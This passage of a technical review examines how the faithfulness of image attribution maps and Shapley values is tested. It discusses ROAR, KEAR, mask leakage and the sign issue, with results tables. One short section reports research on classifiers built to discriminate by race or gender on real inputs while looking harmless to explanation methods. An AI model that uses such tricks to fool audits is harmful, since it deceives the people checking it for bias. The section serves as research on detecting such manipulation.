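The two columns differ in the row for $x_2$. On-distribution, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the expected output is 1. Off-distribution, $x_1$ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the calculation averages $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,1)$, even though (0, 1) never occurs in the data.

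In the on-distribution column, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's average over the two orders is 1/4. In the off-distribution column, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the scores are 1/2 and 0. A second network, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, also has on-distribution scores of 1/4 and 1/4, but its off-distribution scores are 0 and 1/2. Only the off-distribution scores show which feature each network uses.

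A deletion test with realistic fills can't distinguish these networks either. If someone deletes one feature and fills the gap realistically, the other feature determines the fill, so neither network's output changes.

The problem is less severe when the features sometimes differ. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which warns against on-distribution values for highly correlated features, uses a version of this example in which the features agree with probability $p$. For the input (1, 1), the on-distribution score of the unused feature is $(p-\tfrac12)/2$. With $p=0.9$, that is 0.2, against 0.3 for the feature the network uses. The unused feature still gets a large share, but the scores of $f$ and $g$ now differ, and one real input in ten shows the difference directly. The objection therefore applies fully only to features that always agree in the data.

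### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each version suits a different purpose. Off-distribution values are true to the model because they always give zero to a feature the model ignores, while on-distribution values are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. In one experiment, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit on-distribution because it is correlated with the inputs.

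They illustrate the first purpose with a bank that must tell rejected applicants what to change. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values, up to ten per applicant. Predicted risk fell far more when they followed the off-distribution ranking than when they followed the in-distribution one. This result is largely a matter of algebra, because the experiment replaces features in the same way the off-distribution values do. In a linear model, a feature's off-distribution value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight, $x_i$ its value for the applicant, and $\mu_i$ its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount.

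Their second example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The on-distribution ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants this result because they use the model only to learn about the genes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most uses of explainable AI call for being true to the model. That counts against requiring in-distribution inputs, since faithfulness concerns what the network does. But *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that on-distribution values are true to both the data and the model. In its examples, the preferred values still depend on the use, with off-distribution values preferred in court and on-distribution values in a hospital. Crediting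 a feature the model doesn't use can also be useful when a lender is forbidden to use that feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which another variable stands in for the forbidden one. But it finds serious problems with both kinds of values, because on-distribution values require a further model of how the features are related, and off-distribution values use inputs unlike the training data.

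The choice matters a great deal for images, whose neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when all features are independent.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Some behaviour on strange images comes from the training data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to each network's confidence, until 5% of the image was left. A ResNet-18 labelled 94.76% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.17% of the full images, and was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people labelling such remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy.

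Carter and colleagues tested whether the network's confidence in the remnants, which look like scattered dots, was an accident. They trained new networks on the remnants alone, and these labelled the remnants of unseen test images with 94.96% accuracy, so the dots carry a signal that holds across the data set. Some of that signal may lie in the positions of the dots, because the original network's prediction guided which pixels were kept. Random selection avoids this, and networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels still reached about 51% accuracy, five times the accuracy of guessing.

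On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed only 9% of an image, on average, to reach at least 90% confidence. The pixels it needed often lay near the border. They included the plate and table for a pizza, bamboo for a giant panda, and sky for a traffic light. A map that faithfully described this network would look wrong to a person. A tester who did not use masked images might never have found these cues.

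Carter and colleagues also gave one ResNet-18's remnants to a second ResNet-18 with a different random seed. The second network's accuracy was 25.8%, though the two do about equally well on full images. The comparison favours the first network because the remnants were chosen using its outputs, but the size of the gap still supports the concern of Hase and colleagues. The signal is in the data, but a network's response to a heavily masked image depends strongly on its seed.

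### Manipulating what lies outside the data

If the data don't constrain a network's outputs on unrealistic inputs, someone can choose those outputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that in some settings one can alter a function outside the data to produce any desired off-distribution Shapley values without changing its outputs on the data.

The two-feature example shows how. Keep the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) as they were, and let the function return $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the off-distribution scores become

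$$\phi_1=\tfrac14(1+a-b),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14(1+b-a)$$

The network that uses only $x_1$ has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so its scores are 1/2 and 0, as before. With $a=3$ and $b=0$, the scores are 1 and −1/2. Changing $a$ and $b$ can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 1/2, without changing the network's output on any real input. These scores correctly describe the altered function, but they depend on inputs that no one will ever submit.

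Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested a deliberate version of this. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions. They used tabular data on credit and crime, and models that base their predictions on race or gender for real people but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. When they compared explanations naming the true feature with explanations naming a harmless one, two measures that alter the inputs did not score the true explanation higher in 10 of 20 cases.

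Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, succeeded in all ten of its cases. It takes an explanation's top-ranked features, finds the real data points most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the input being explained. Because AXE never creates a new input, it cannot distinguish $f$ from $g$. Each feature perfectly predicts both networks' outputs, so AXE gives a perfect score to either explanation of either network. Rawal and colleagues also want explanations to differ when models use different mechanisms, and no measure based on real inputs alone can ensure that.

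Standard image classifiers are not built to deceive. But a random seed can do by accident some of what an attacker does on purpose.

### Which inputs matter depends on the use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to handle the dispute. They hold that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparison inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. These choices can reverse a verdict, because any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as the paper shows. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use must justify the choices.

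On this view, a hospital that will use a network only on scans like those in its training set has reason to insist on in-distribution tests, while an engineer preparing a network for new conditions has reason to test outside the distribution. But the engineer needs images of conditions the network may face, such as boats on trailers. The ordinary deletion test produces images such as boats with black squares over them, which rarely resemble anything people expect in use. The case for out-of-distribution inputs therefore gives the deletion test little support, except for people who want to know about the function as a whole.

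Users' preferences are less clear. Financial or other specialists may find unrealistic comparisons easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a Shapley variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common. A clear explanation can still be misleading, so this result does not settle which inputs a test should use.

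### Two definitions that build the requirement in

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it. They require an explanation method to work from the unmodified data set, without creating artificial inputs. LIME fails this requirement because it relies on randomly altered copies of inputs, and the usual way of estimating Shapley values fails because it mixes features from different examples. Computing Shapley values by retraining the classifier on every subset of features passes, but there are too many subsets for this to be feasible.

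Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, scores a feature by how typical its value is of examples that the classifier puts in the predicted class, minus how typical it is of all other examples. It uses only the data and the classifier's predictions for them, so two networks with the same predictions always get the same scores. Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and sampled Shapley values have a different aim, which is to understand a model over its whole input space. They think this aim has limited practical use, but the boat on a trailer is a reason to doubt that.

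Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, allow artificial inputs if training prepared the model for them. Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions, for a chosen set of alterations and a tolerance $\xi$. Agreement requires the attribution to predict how much each alteration changes the logit:

$$\big|\Delta f-\widehat{\Delta f}\big|\le\xi$$

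where $\Delta f$ is the observed change and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the change that the attribution scores imply. Validity requires that the model was trained on such alterations or explicitly regularised for them. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by restoring masked words, so a text with a masked word is in-distribution for it.

By this definition, a deletion test on an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 can't establish faithfulness, however well a map predicts the drops. Meeting the condition also changes the network. If training had hidden $x_1$ from the two-feature network half the time, the network would have had to learn to use $x_2$ as well. The test would then be valid, but for a changed network that no longer ignores $x_2$.

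### A checklist for tests

These arguments, together with the known faults of deletion tests, suggest six criteria.

- **The test inputs match the training inputs.** Otherwise the scores depend on outputs that the training data never constrained.
- **The mask does not leak the class.** A network trained on masked images can learn to read the label from the shape of the hole.
- **The tested network is the one that the maps explain.** A result for another network is only indirect evidence.
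- **A random control shows what a useless map would score.** Without one, no one would have noticed that random deletion beat Grad-CAM on the plant-disease classifier.
- **Scores are comparable across networks.** Doubling every logit changes the probabilities, and with them the area under a deletion curve, but leaves the order of the patches' effects on the logit unchanged.
- **The images are natural photographs.** Results on computer-drawn pictures may not carry over.

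Hesse and colleagues compared five protocols on four criteria: matching inputs, leakage, comparability and natural images. The table adds the other two criteria. Single deletion removes one region at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the network's output with the map's scores. ROAR retrains networks after deleting the top-scored pixels. FunnyBirds uses drawn birds with removable parts, and IDSDS fine-tunes one network to accept images with a deleted patch.

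| Criterion | Deletion test | Single deletion | ROAR | FunnyBirds | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No mask leakage | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once fine-tuned |
| Random control | Can be added | Zero correlation | Included | Can be added | Zero correlation |
| Comparable across networks | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
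| Natural images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Not applicable" means that the network never trained on masks and so couldn't learn their shapes. Masks can still affect its output, as the "crossword puzzle" predictions showed. "Zero correlation" means that a random map scores about zero on average, so the scale has a built-in control.

IDSDS comes closest to meeting all six criteria, although Hesse and colleagues, who designed it, also chose four of them. It is weakest on the same-network criterion. The maps and the test both use the fine-tuned copy, so a user who wants to explain the original ResNet-50 has to assume that fine-tuning largely preserved how the network uses the image.

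## Retraining the network after removing the important pixels

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on photographs with grey holes, so ROAR, the test that Hooker and colleagues designed, trains a new network on them. The test has four steps.

1. Train a network on the intact images, and compute its attribution map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored pixels with the data set's mean colour. Make separate versions of the data set with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
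3. For each version, train new networks of the same architecture from random starting weights, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do the same with two controls that ignore the network. One ranks pixels at random. The other is the Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges.

Low accuracy is evidence for the map, because it means the new networks could not predict the labels from the remaining pixels. A useful map should lower accuracy more than either control does.

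### A toy example with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which they knew where the information was. Each example has 16 features and a label $y$:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1 \text{ if } z>0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ and the 16 entries of $\epsilon$ are random and new for each example, while the vectors $a$ and $d$ stay fixed. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, which is roughly ten times as strong as the signal.

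The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Hooker and colleagues deleted features in that order and retrained a linear model each time. Accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly from the start, so the worst ranking looked like a good one.

A smaller version shows why. Let $x_1=z/10+\eta$, $x_2=\eta$ and $x_3=\eta$. A linear model can recover the signal by computing $x_1-(x_2+x_3)/2$, which cancels the noise. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes this model's output to $z/10+\eta/2$, where the noise is five times as strong as the signal. A model trained without $x_2$ computes $x_1-x_3$ instead, which still recovers the signal without noise.

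The example shows that ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data. It gives weaker support for using ROAR to test explanations, because the original model does use $x_2$. A map that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would be wrong about that model, even though $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about the label.

### Results on ResNet-50

Hooker and colleagues ran their main experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared 18 attribution methods and variants, and trained five networks on each altered data set.

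Nine of the 18 apply SmoothGrad or one of two variants, each with 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same result when the mean is close to zero.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks retrained after the top 90% of pixels were deleted. The methods in the last three rows all average maps from Integrated Gradients.

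| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random control | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
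| VarGrad | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than both controls. SmoothGrad, which averages several maps, did worse than a single map and took 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. When applied to plain gradients instead of Integrated Gradients, they lowered ImageNet accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively.

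Without retraining, accuracy fell fast even under random deletion, which left the ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.5%. The three basic methods had seemed to work because accuracy fell fast for them too.

Hooker and colleagues describe the basic methods as worse than random at every fraction deleted. In their results, however, Guided Backpropagation beat the random control on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were deleted, by between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

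Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the scores of a single map without averaging. This made all three basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring changes the ranking only by discarding the signs, which moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom to the top. They concluded that a score's size may matter more than its sign, but that this does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They noticed that those two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels, and left the reason to future work.

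### The retrained network is not the explained one

A conference reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked what ROAR measures, since it trains many new networks and never tests the original one. The reviewer's example was a network that labels handwritten digits from marks in the image corners that reveal the label. A faithful map highlights the corners. Once those pixels are removed, a new network learns to read the digits. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that highlights both the corners and the digits gets a better score, even though the original network ignored the digits.

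Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the deleted pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. The digit example weakens even the first inference, because the map that highlights too much also makes accuracy drop.

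ROAR also gives each method a single score for a whole data set. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this score as the average informativeness of the features the method selects, and notes that it does not directly assess the explanation of any single input. A doctor would therefore learn little from the score about whether the map for a particular retinal image is right.

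Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the shift in distribution. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used 21 measures to compare explanation methods and left out retraining, on the grounds that it can be misleading in certain situations.

### Redundant pixels hide a good ranking

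If two pixels carry the same information and the network uses only one of them, a faithful map highlights that one. After it is removed, the retrained network uses the other, and accuracy doesn't fall. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, as the 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues tested removing several different fractions of the pixels, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant copy was gone.

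Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed a more direct remedy for text classifiers. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a map highlights "great" and the tester masks it, the network can still classify the review from "liked". In Recursive ROAR, the tester masks a small share of the words, retrains the network, computes new maps from it, and uses them to choose the next share to mask. The retrained network has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now highlights it.

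They repeated the 16-feature example, using the linear model's weights as the explanation. Ordinary ROAR gave this explanation a worse score than the ideal ranking, while the recursive version gave both the same score. On long medical records with many redundancies, gradient-based masking beat random masking only in the recursive version.

Recomputing the maps after each round of retraining makes the mismatch between networks worse. After the first round, the maps explain retrained networks, so the test assesses the attribution method across a series of networks and provides even less evidence about the original network's maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that some simple models require recomputed maps, but judged that recomputing them was unnecessary for deep networks and would take too much computation at the scale of their experiments.

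### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticise ROAR with the help of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone transforms a signal without access to its source, the result can't contain more information about the source than the signal did. Blurring an attribution map is a transformation of this kind. Let $A$ be the map, $\tilde A$ the blurred map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the network together with the attribution method. Then

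$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If blurring nevertheless improves the ROAR score, a better score does not imply a more informative map.

Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with a two-feature example. The features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. The map ranks the first feature highest for one value of $Z$ and the second feature highest for the other, and the tester deletes the highest-ranked feature. The informative feature remains half the time, so the best possible accuracy is 75% on average. If every map instead ranks the first feature highest, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score, even though the map is now constant and contains no information about $Z$.

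They then tested real maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (bird photographs). They slightly blurred nine kinds of map, including the two controls, and ran ROAR with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels deleted. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby lowered it in 74. The same happened with ROAD, a later variant of the test.

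The inequality alone does not discredit ROAR. Turning a map upside down preserves all its information about the network, but any sensible test must give the reversed map a different score. Blurring removes information but can make a map more accurate, just as the average of several noisy measurements is usually closer to the truth than any one of them. A good test can therefore give a map a higher score after blurring.

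Their comparison of two random controls is harder to explain away. One deletes random single pixels, and the other deletes a random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy on CUB-200 after retraining, in per cent.

| Fraction deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

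Neither control uses the network, but the rectangle looks like an excellent attribution method. A retrained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a missing rectangle includes the neighbours too. Song and colleagues also found that, across the real methods, accuracy closely followed the raggedness of the mask, which explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in each test.

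This casts doubt on the most encouraging result in the original experiment. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad delete whole objects, and Hooker and colleagues compared them only with controls that delete scattered pixels or thin edges. A reviewer of their paper had warned that ROAR might favour coarse maps, and suggested including Grad-CAM or making all maps equally coarse.

The problem also affects current work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that deleting half of the pixels using its new method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, below the result for any competing method. The paper cites this as evidence that its method best identifies the features essential to the network's decisions. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with equally smooth random masks.

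### Pixels with negative scores survive deletion

Integrated Gradients can give a pixel a positive or negative score. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes strongly negative pixels last. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that these pixels are the main reason good methods appear worse than random, a problem they call the sign issue.

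One of their examples is a handwritten 7. Its long stroke resembles a 1, so a map for "7" may give the stroke negative scores and the horizontal bar positive ones. Deleting the top-scored pixels then removes the bar and leaves something like a 1. In pictures of a real 1, the stroke is the main evidence for the label, so it has positive scores and is deleted. A network retrained on the altered data set therefore learns that a visible stroke means "7".

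Cai and colleagues state the effect as a theorem. They call a set of features secondary evidence for a class if it is informative about that class but more informative about another. If these features have negative scores for that class and the tester deletes the highest-scoring features first, the secondary evidence becomes more informative about the class than it was in the original data.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and the stroke appears in all the 1s, 60 of the 7s, and no other images. Before deletion, 60 of the 160 images with the stroke are 7s, or 37.5%. After deletion, only those 60 images still have the stroke, so the proportion is 100%. The mutual information between the stroke and the label "7" rises from 0.08 to 0.23 bits.

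The proof assumes that deletion removes the shared feature from every image of the other class and from no image of the first class. It also uses an approximation that is inaccurate if the feature almost never occurs in the first class. In that case, the theorem can be false, but little evidence remains for a retrained network to use.

A pixel can have a negative score even when it supports the class. Suppose there are two classes, and a region raises the first logit from 1 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1. The region supports the first class, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so a map computed for the probability gives the region a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such a region a weak positive contributor. This is one way parts of the object itself can end up at the bottom of a good ranking.

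The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output, so a dark pixel can be strong evidence for a class and still have a negative gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used the size of the gradient for their maps, while Hooker and colleagues used the signed values in their main comparison. Part of the gradient's poor result therefore comes from ranking pixels by signed values, which Simonyan and colleagues did not propose.

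### Keeping the top pixels and retraining less

The simplest fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues write this method as |ROAR|. It addresses the sign issue but not redundancy.

Their other repair, Keep And Retrain (KEAR), deletes the lowest-scored pixels first instead of the highest, and a good map keeps accuracy high. KEAR is easier to do well on than ROAR because a map only has to find enough of the informative pixels in the data, rather than all of them, including those the network never used.

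Hooker and colleagues had already tried this and found that it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones. The sign issue in ROAR affected only the signed maps, so ROAR looked better at separating methods than it was.

Cai and colleagues ran both tests with 90% of the pixels deleted, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). If a map is good, the retrained network has low accuracy on ROAR and high accuracy on KEAR.

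| Ranking | MNIST ROAR | MNIST KEAR | CIFAR-10 ROAR | CIFAR-10 KEAR | STL-10 ROAR | STL-10 KEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

Under ROAR, every method again does worse than the random control, although the difference for Integrated Gradients on STL-10 is within the noise. Under KEAR, all the methods match or beat the random control, and Integrated Gradients does best each time.

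ROAR leaves the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels, and KEAR leaves the highest-scored tenth. Cai and colleagues suggest that, for a good method, the highest-scored tenth should be more informative than the lowest-scored tenth. Integrated Gradients meets this condition on all three datasets, but the gradient and SmoothGrad meet it only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, their lowest-scored pixels were slightly more useful than their highest-scored ones, so their good KEAR results don't show that they ranked the pixels correctly.

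Cai and colleagues also reduced the training required with KAFT (Keep And Fine-Tune), which continues training the explained network on altered images, using a fifth of the training set. KAFT-C adjusts only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into logits. It uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the usual training time, making it about 100 times faster than KEAR. |RAFT-C| deletes the pixels with the largest absolute scores and then adjusts the head in the same way.

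Because KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| freeze the rest of the network, they stay closer to the network that the maps explain. But the frozen layers were not trained on images with missing pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels deleted, accuracy was 63.34% after full retraining, 42.17% after fine-tuning and 19.12% after adjusting only the head, compared with 10% for guessing. Adjusting only the head leaves much of the accuracy loss that full retraining can recover, so the objection to the ordinary deletion test still partly applies to KAFT-C.

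Cai and colleagues used the two fast tests on an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 that labels 76.13% of intact ImageNet images correctly. The first two columns below give its accuracy with 40% of the pixels deleted. The last column gives the area between the two curves over all fractions of deleted pixels, from the published version of their paper. A random ranking has an area of zero because its two curves are the same.

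| Ranking | KAFT-C (higher is better) | \|RAFT-C\| (lower is better) | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 43.27 | 43.27 | 0 |
| Gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 2.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 9.58 |
| Input×Gradient | 46.20 | 29.21 | 13.04 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 20.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 21.50 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 30.07 |

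Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images, and the smoothed version adds noise along the path. All six methods do better than random on |RAFT-C|, but the gradient and SmoothGrad do worse than random on KAFT-C. KAFT-C still ranks pixels by signed score, so it first deletes strongly negative pixels, which are often informative for these two methods.

Integrated Gradients does well partly because of how the test is set up. Cai and colleagues fill the deleted pixels with the same values that Integrated Gradients uses as its reference image. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives the best possible deletion order when the two match. Theory also led them to expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, and they treat this ranking as a sign that their tests work, so the tests can't also confirm the ranking. The advantage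 also depends on the network, since Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31 on a Swin transformer.

### How much of "no better than random" stands

Basic maps did worse than a random ranking in the test that Hooker and colleagues ran, and Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on other data. However, the keep-and-retrain results in the appendix of the original paper suggest that the maps do contain useful information. This table compares ImageNet accuracy when only the highest-scored or only the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels remains. The second column repeats the ROAR results for 90% deletion, with plain gradients in the last two rows.

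| Ranking | Highest tenth remains | Lowest tenth remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of the pixels are both more informative than a random tenth. A map with no information would have matched the random control. These maps did poorly on ROAR because the informative pixels at the bottom of the ranking stayed in the images, as expected from the sign issue. The highest tenth was also more informative than the lowest for all three methods on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, so the signs carry a little information too.

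Some of that information may be about the image more than the network, because the Sobel filter, which only detects edges, also does slightly better than random. But the top tenth of pixels from each of the three methods beat the Sobel filter's top tenth on every dataset, by at least 12 points on Birdsnap. Part of this lead may come from masks that reveal the class.

The plain gradient can still fail as an explanation when its sign is ignored. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and trained one set of networks on the top pixels and another on the bottom ones. They call the first set's accuracy minus the second's DiffROAR, which should be positive for a useful map and zero for a random one. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever they kept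 less than 40% of the pixels. It was positive for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. The result therefore depends on the network as well as the attribution method.

Cai and colleagues also found no benefit on CIFAR-10. When they deleted the 90% of pixels with the largest scores, ignoring sign, the retrained network was slightly more accurate than after random deletion, whether the scores came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The case against the plain gradient on such small photographs therefore still holds after accounting for the sign issue, but the general conclusion against Integrated Gradients does not.

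A preference for solid regions also explains only part of the strong results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Deleting a solid region removes more information than deleting scattered pixels, but keeping only a solid region also preserves less. The two methods show this pattern on ImageNet, where they do very well when their top pixels are removed but no better than random when only those pixels are kept. On Food 101 and Birdsnap, they beat the random control in both tests, which a preference for solid regions alone would not produce. A blob in the middle of the picture, which scored well on the insertion test, might also beat random in both, but Hooker and colleagues did not include that control.

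## When the shape of the deleted region gives away the class

ROAR trains its networks on images with deleted regions, so the networks can learn from the shape of a region as well as from the pixels around it. If a map marks a bird accurately, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a grey silhouette of the bird. The new network may recognise the silhouette and stay accurate, which gives the accurate map a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed this mask leakage, measured it on photographs, and proposed a fill that makes the deleted region hard to detect.

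### Counting the information in a mask

Their analysis uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has none, and a choice among ten equally likely classes has about 3.3 bits. If class $c$ has probability $p(c)$, the entropy of the class is

$$H(C)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

The mutual information $I(X;C)=H(C)-H(C\mid X)$ is how much observing $X$ reduces uncertainty about the class $C$, where $H(C\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If cats and dogs are equally common and the class can always be identified from the picture, the picture carries 1 bit of information about the class.

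Mutual information can stand in for the accuracy that ROAR measures, because it limits the accuracy of any classifier. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image, with the gaps filled. Someone who receives both the mask and the altered image learns the same total about the class, whichever arrives first:

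$$I(C;M)+I(C;x'\mid M)=I(C;x')+I(C;M\mid x')$$

The term $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}}=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

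The evaluation outcome limits the accuracy of the retrained network. Rong and colleagues want a test to measure only the feature information. Mask information is the information about the class that the shape of the deleted region reveals on its own, and the mitigator is the part of the mask information that can't be recovered from the altered image.

With a constant fill, the mitigator is practically zero, because anyone can recover the mask by finding the pixels that have exactly the fill colour, and being told the mask afterwards adds nothing. All of the mask information then counts towards the outcome. The mask information would be zero if the mask were drawn independently of the image, but a mask made from an attribution map depends on the image.

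### An object on the left or on the right

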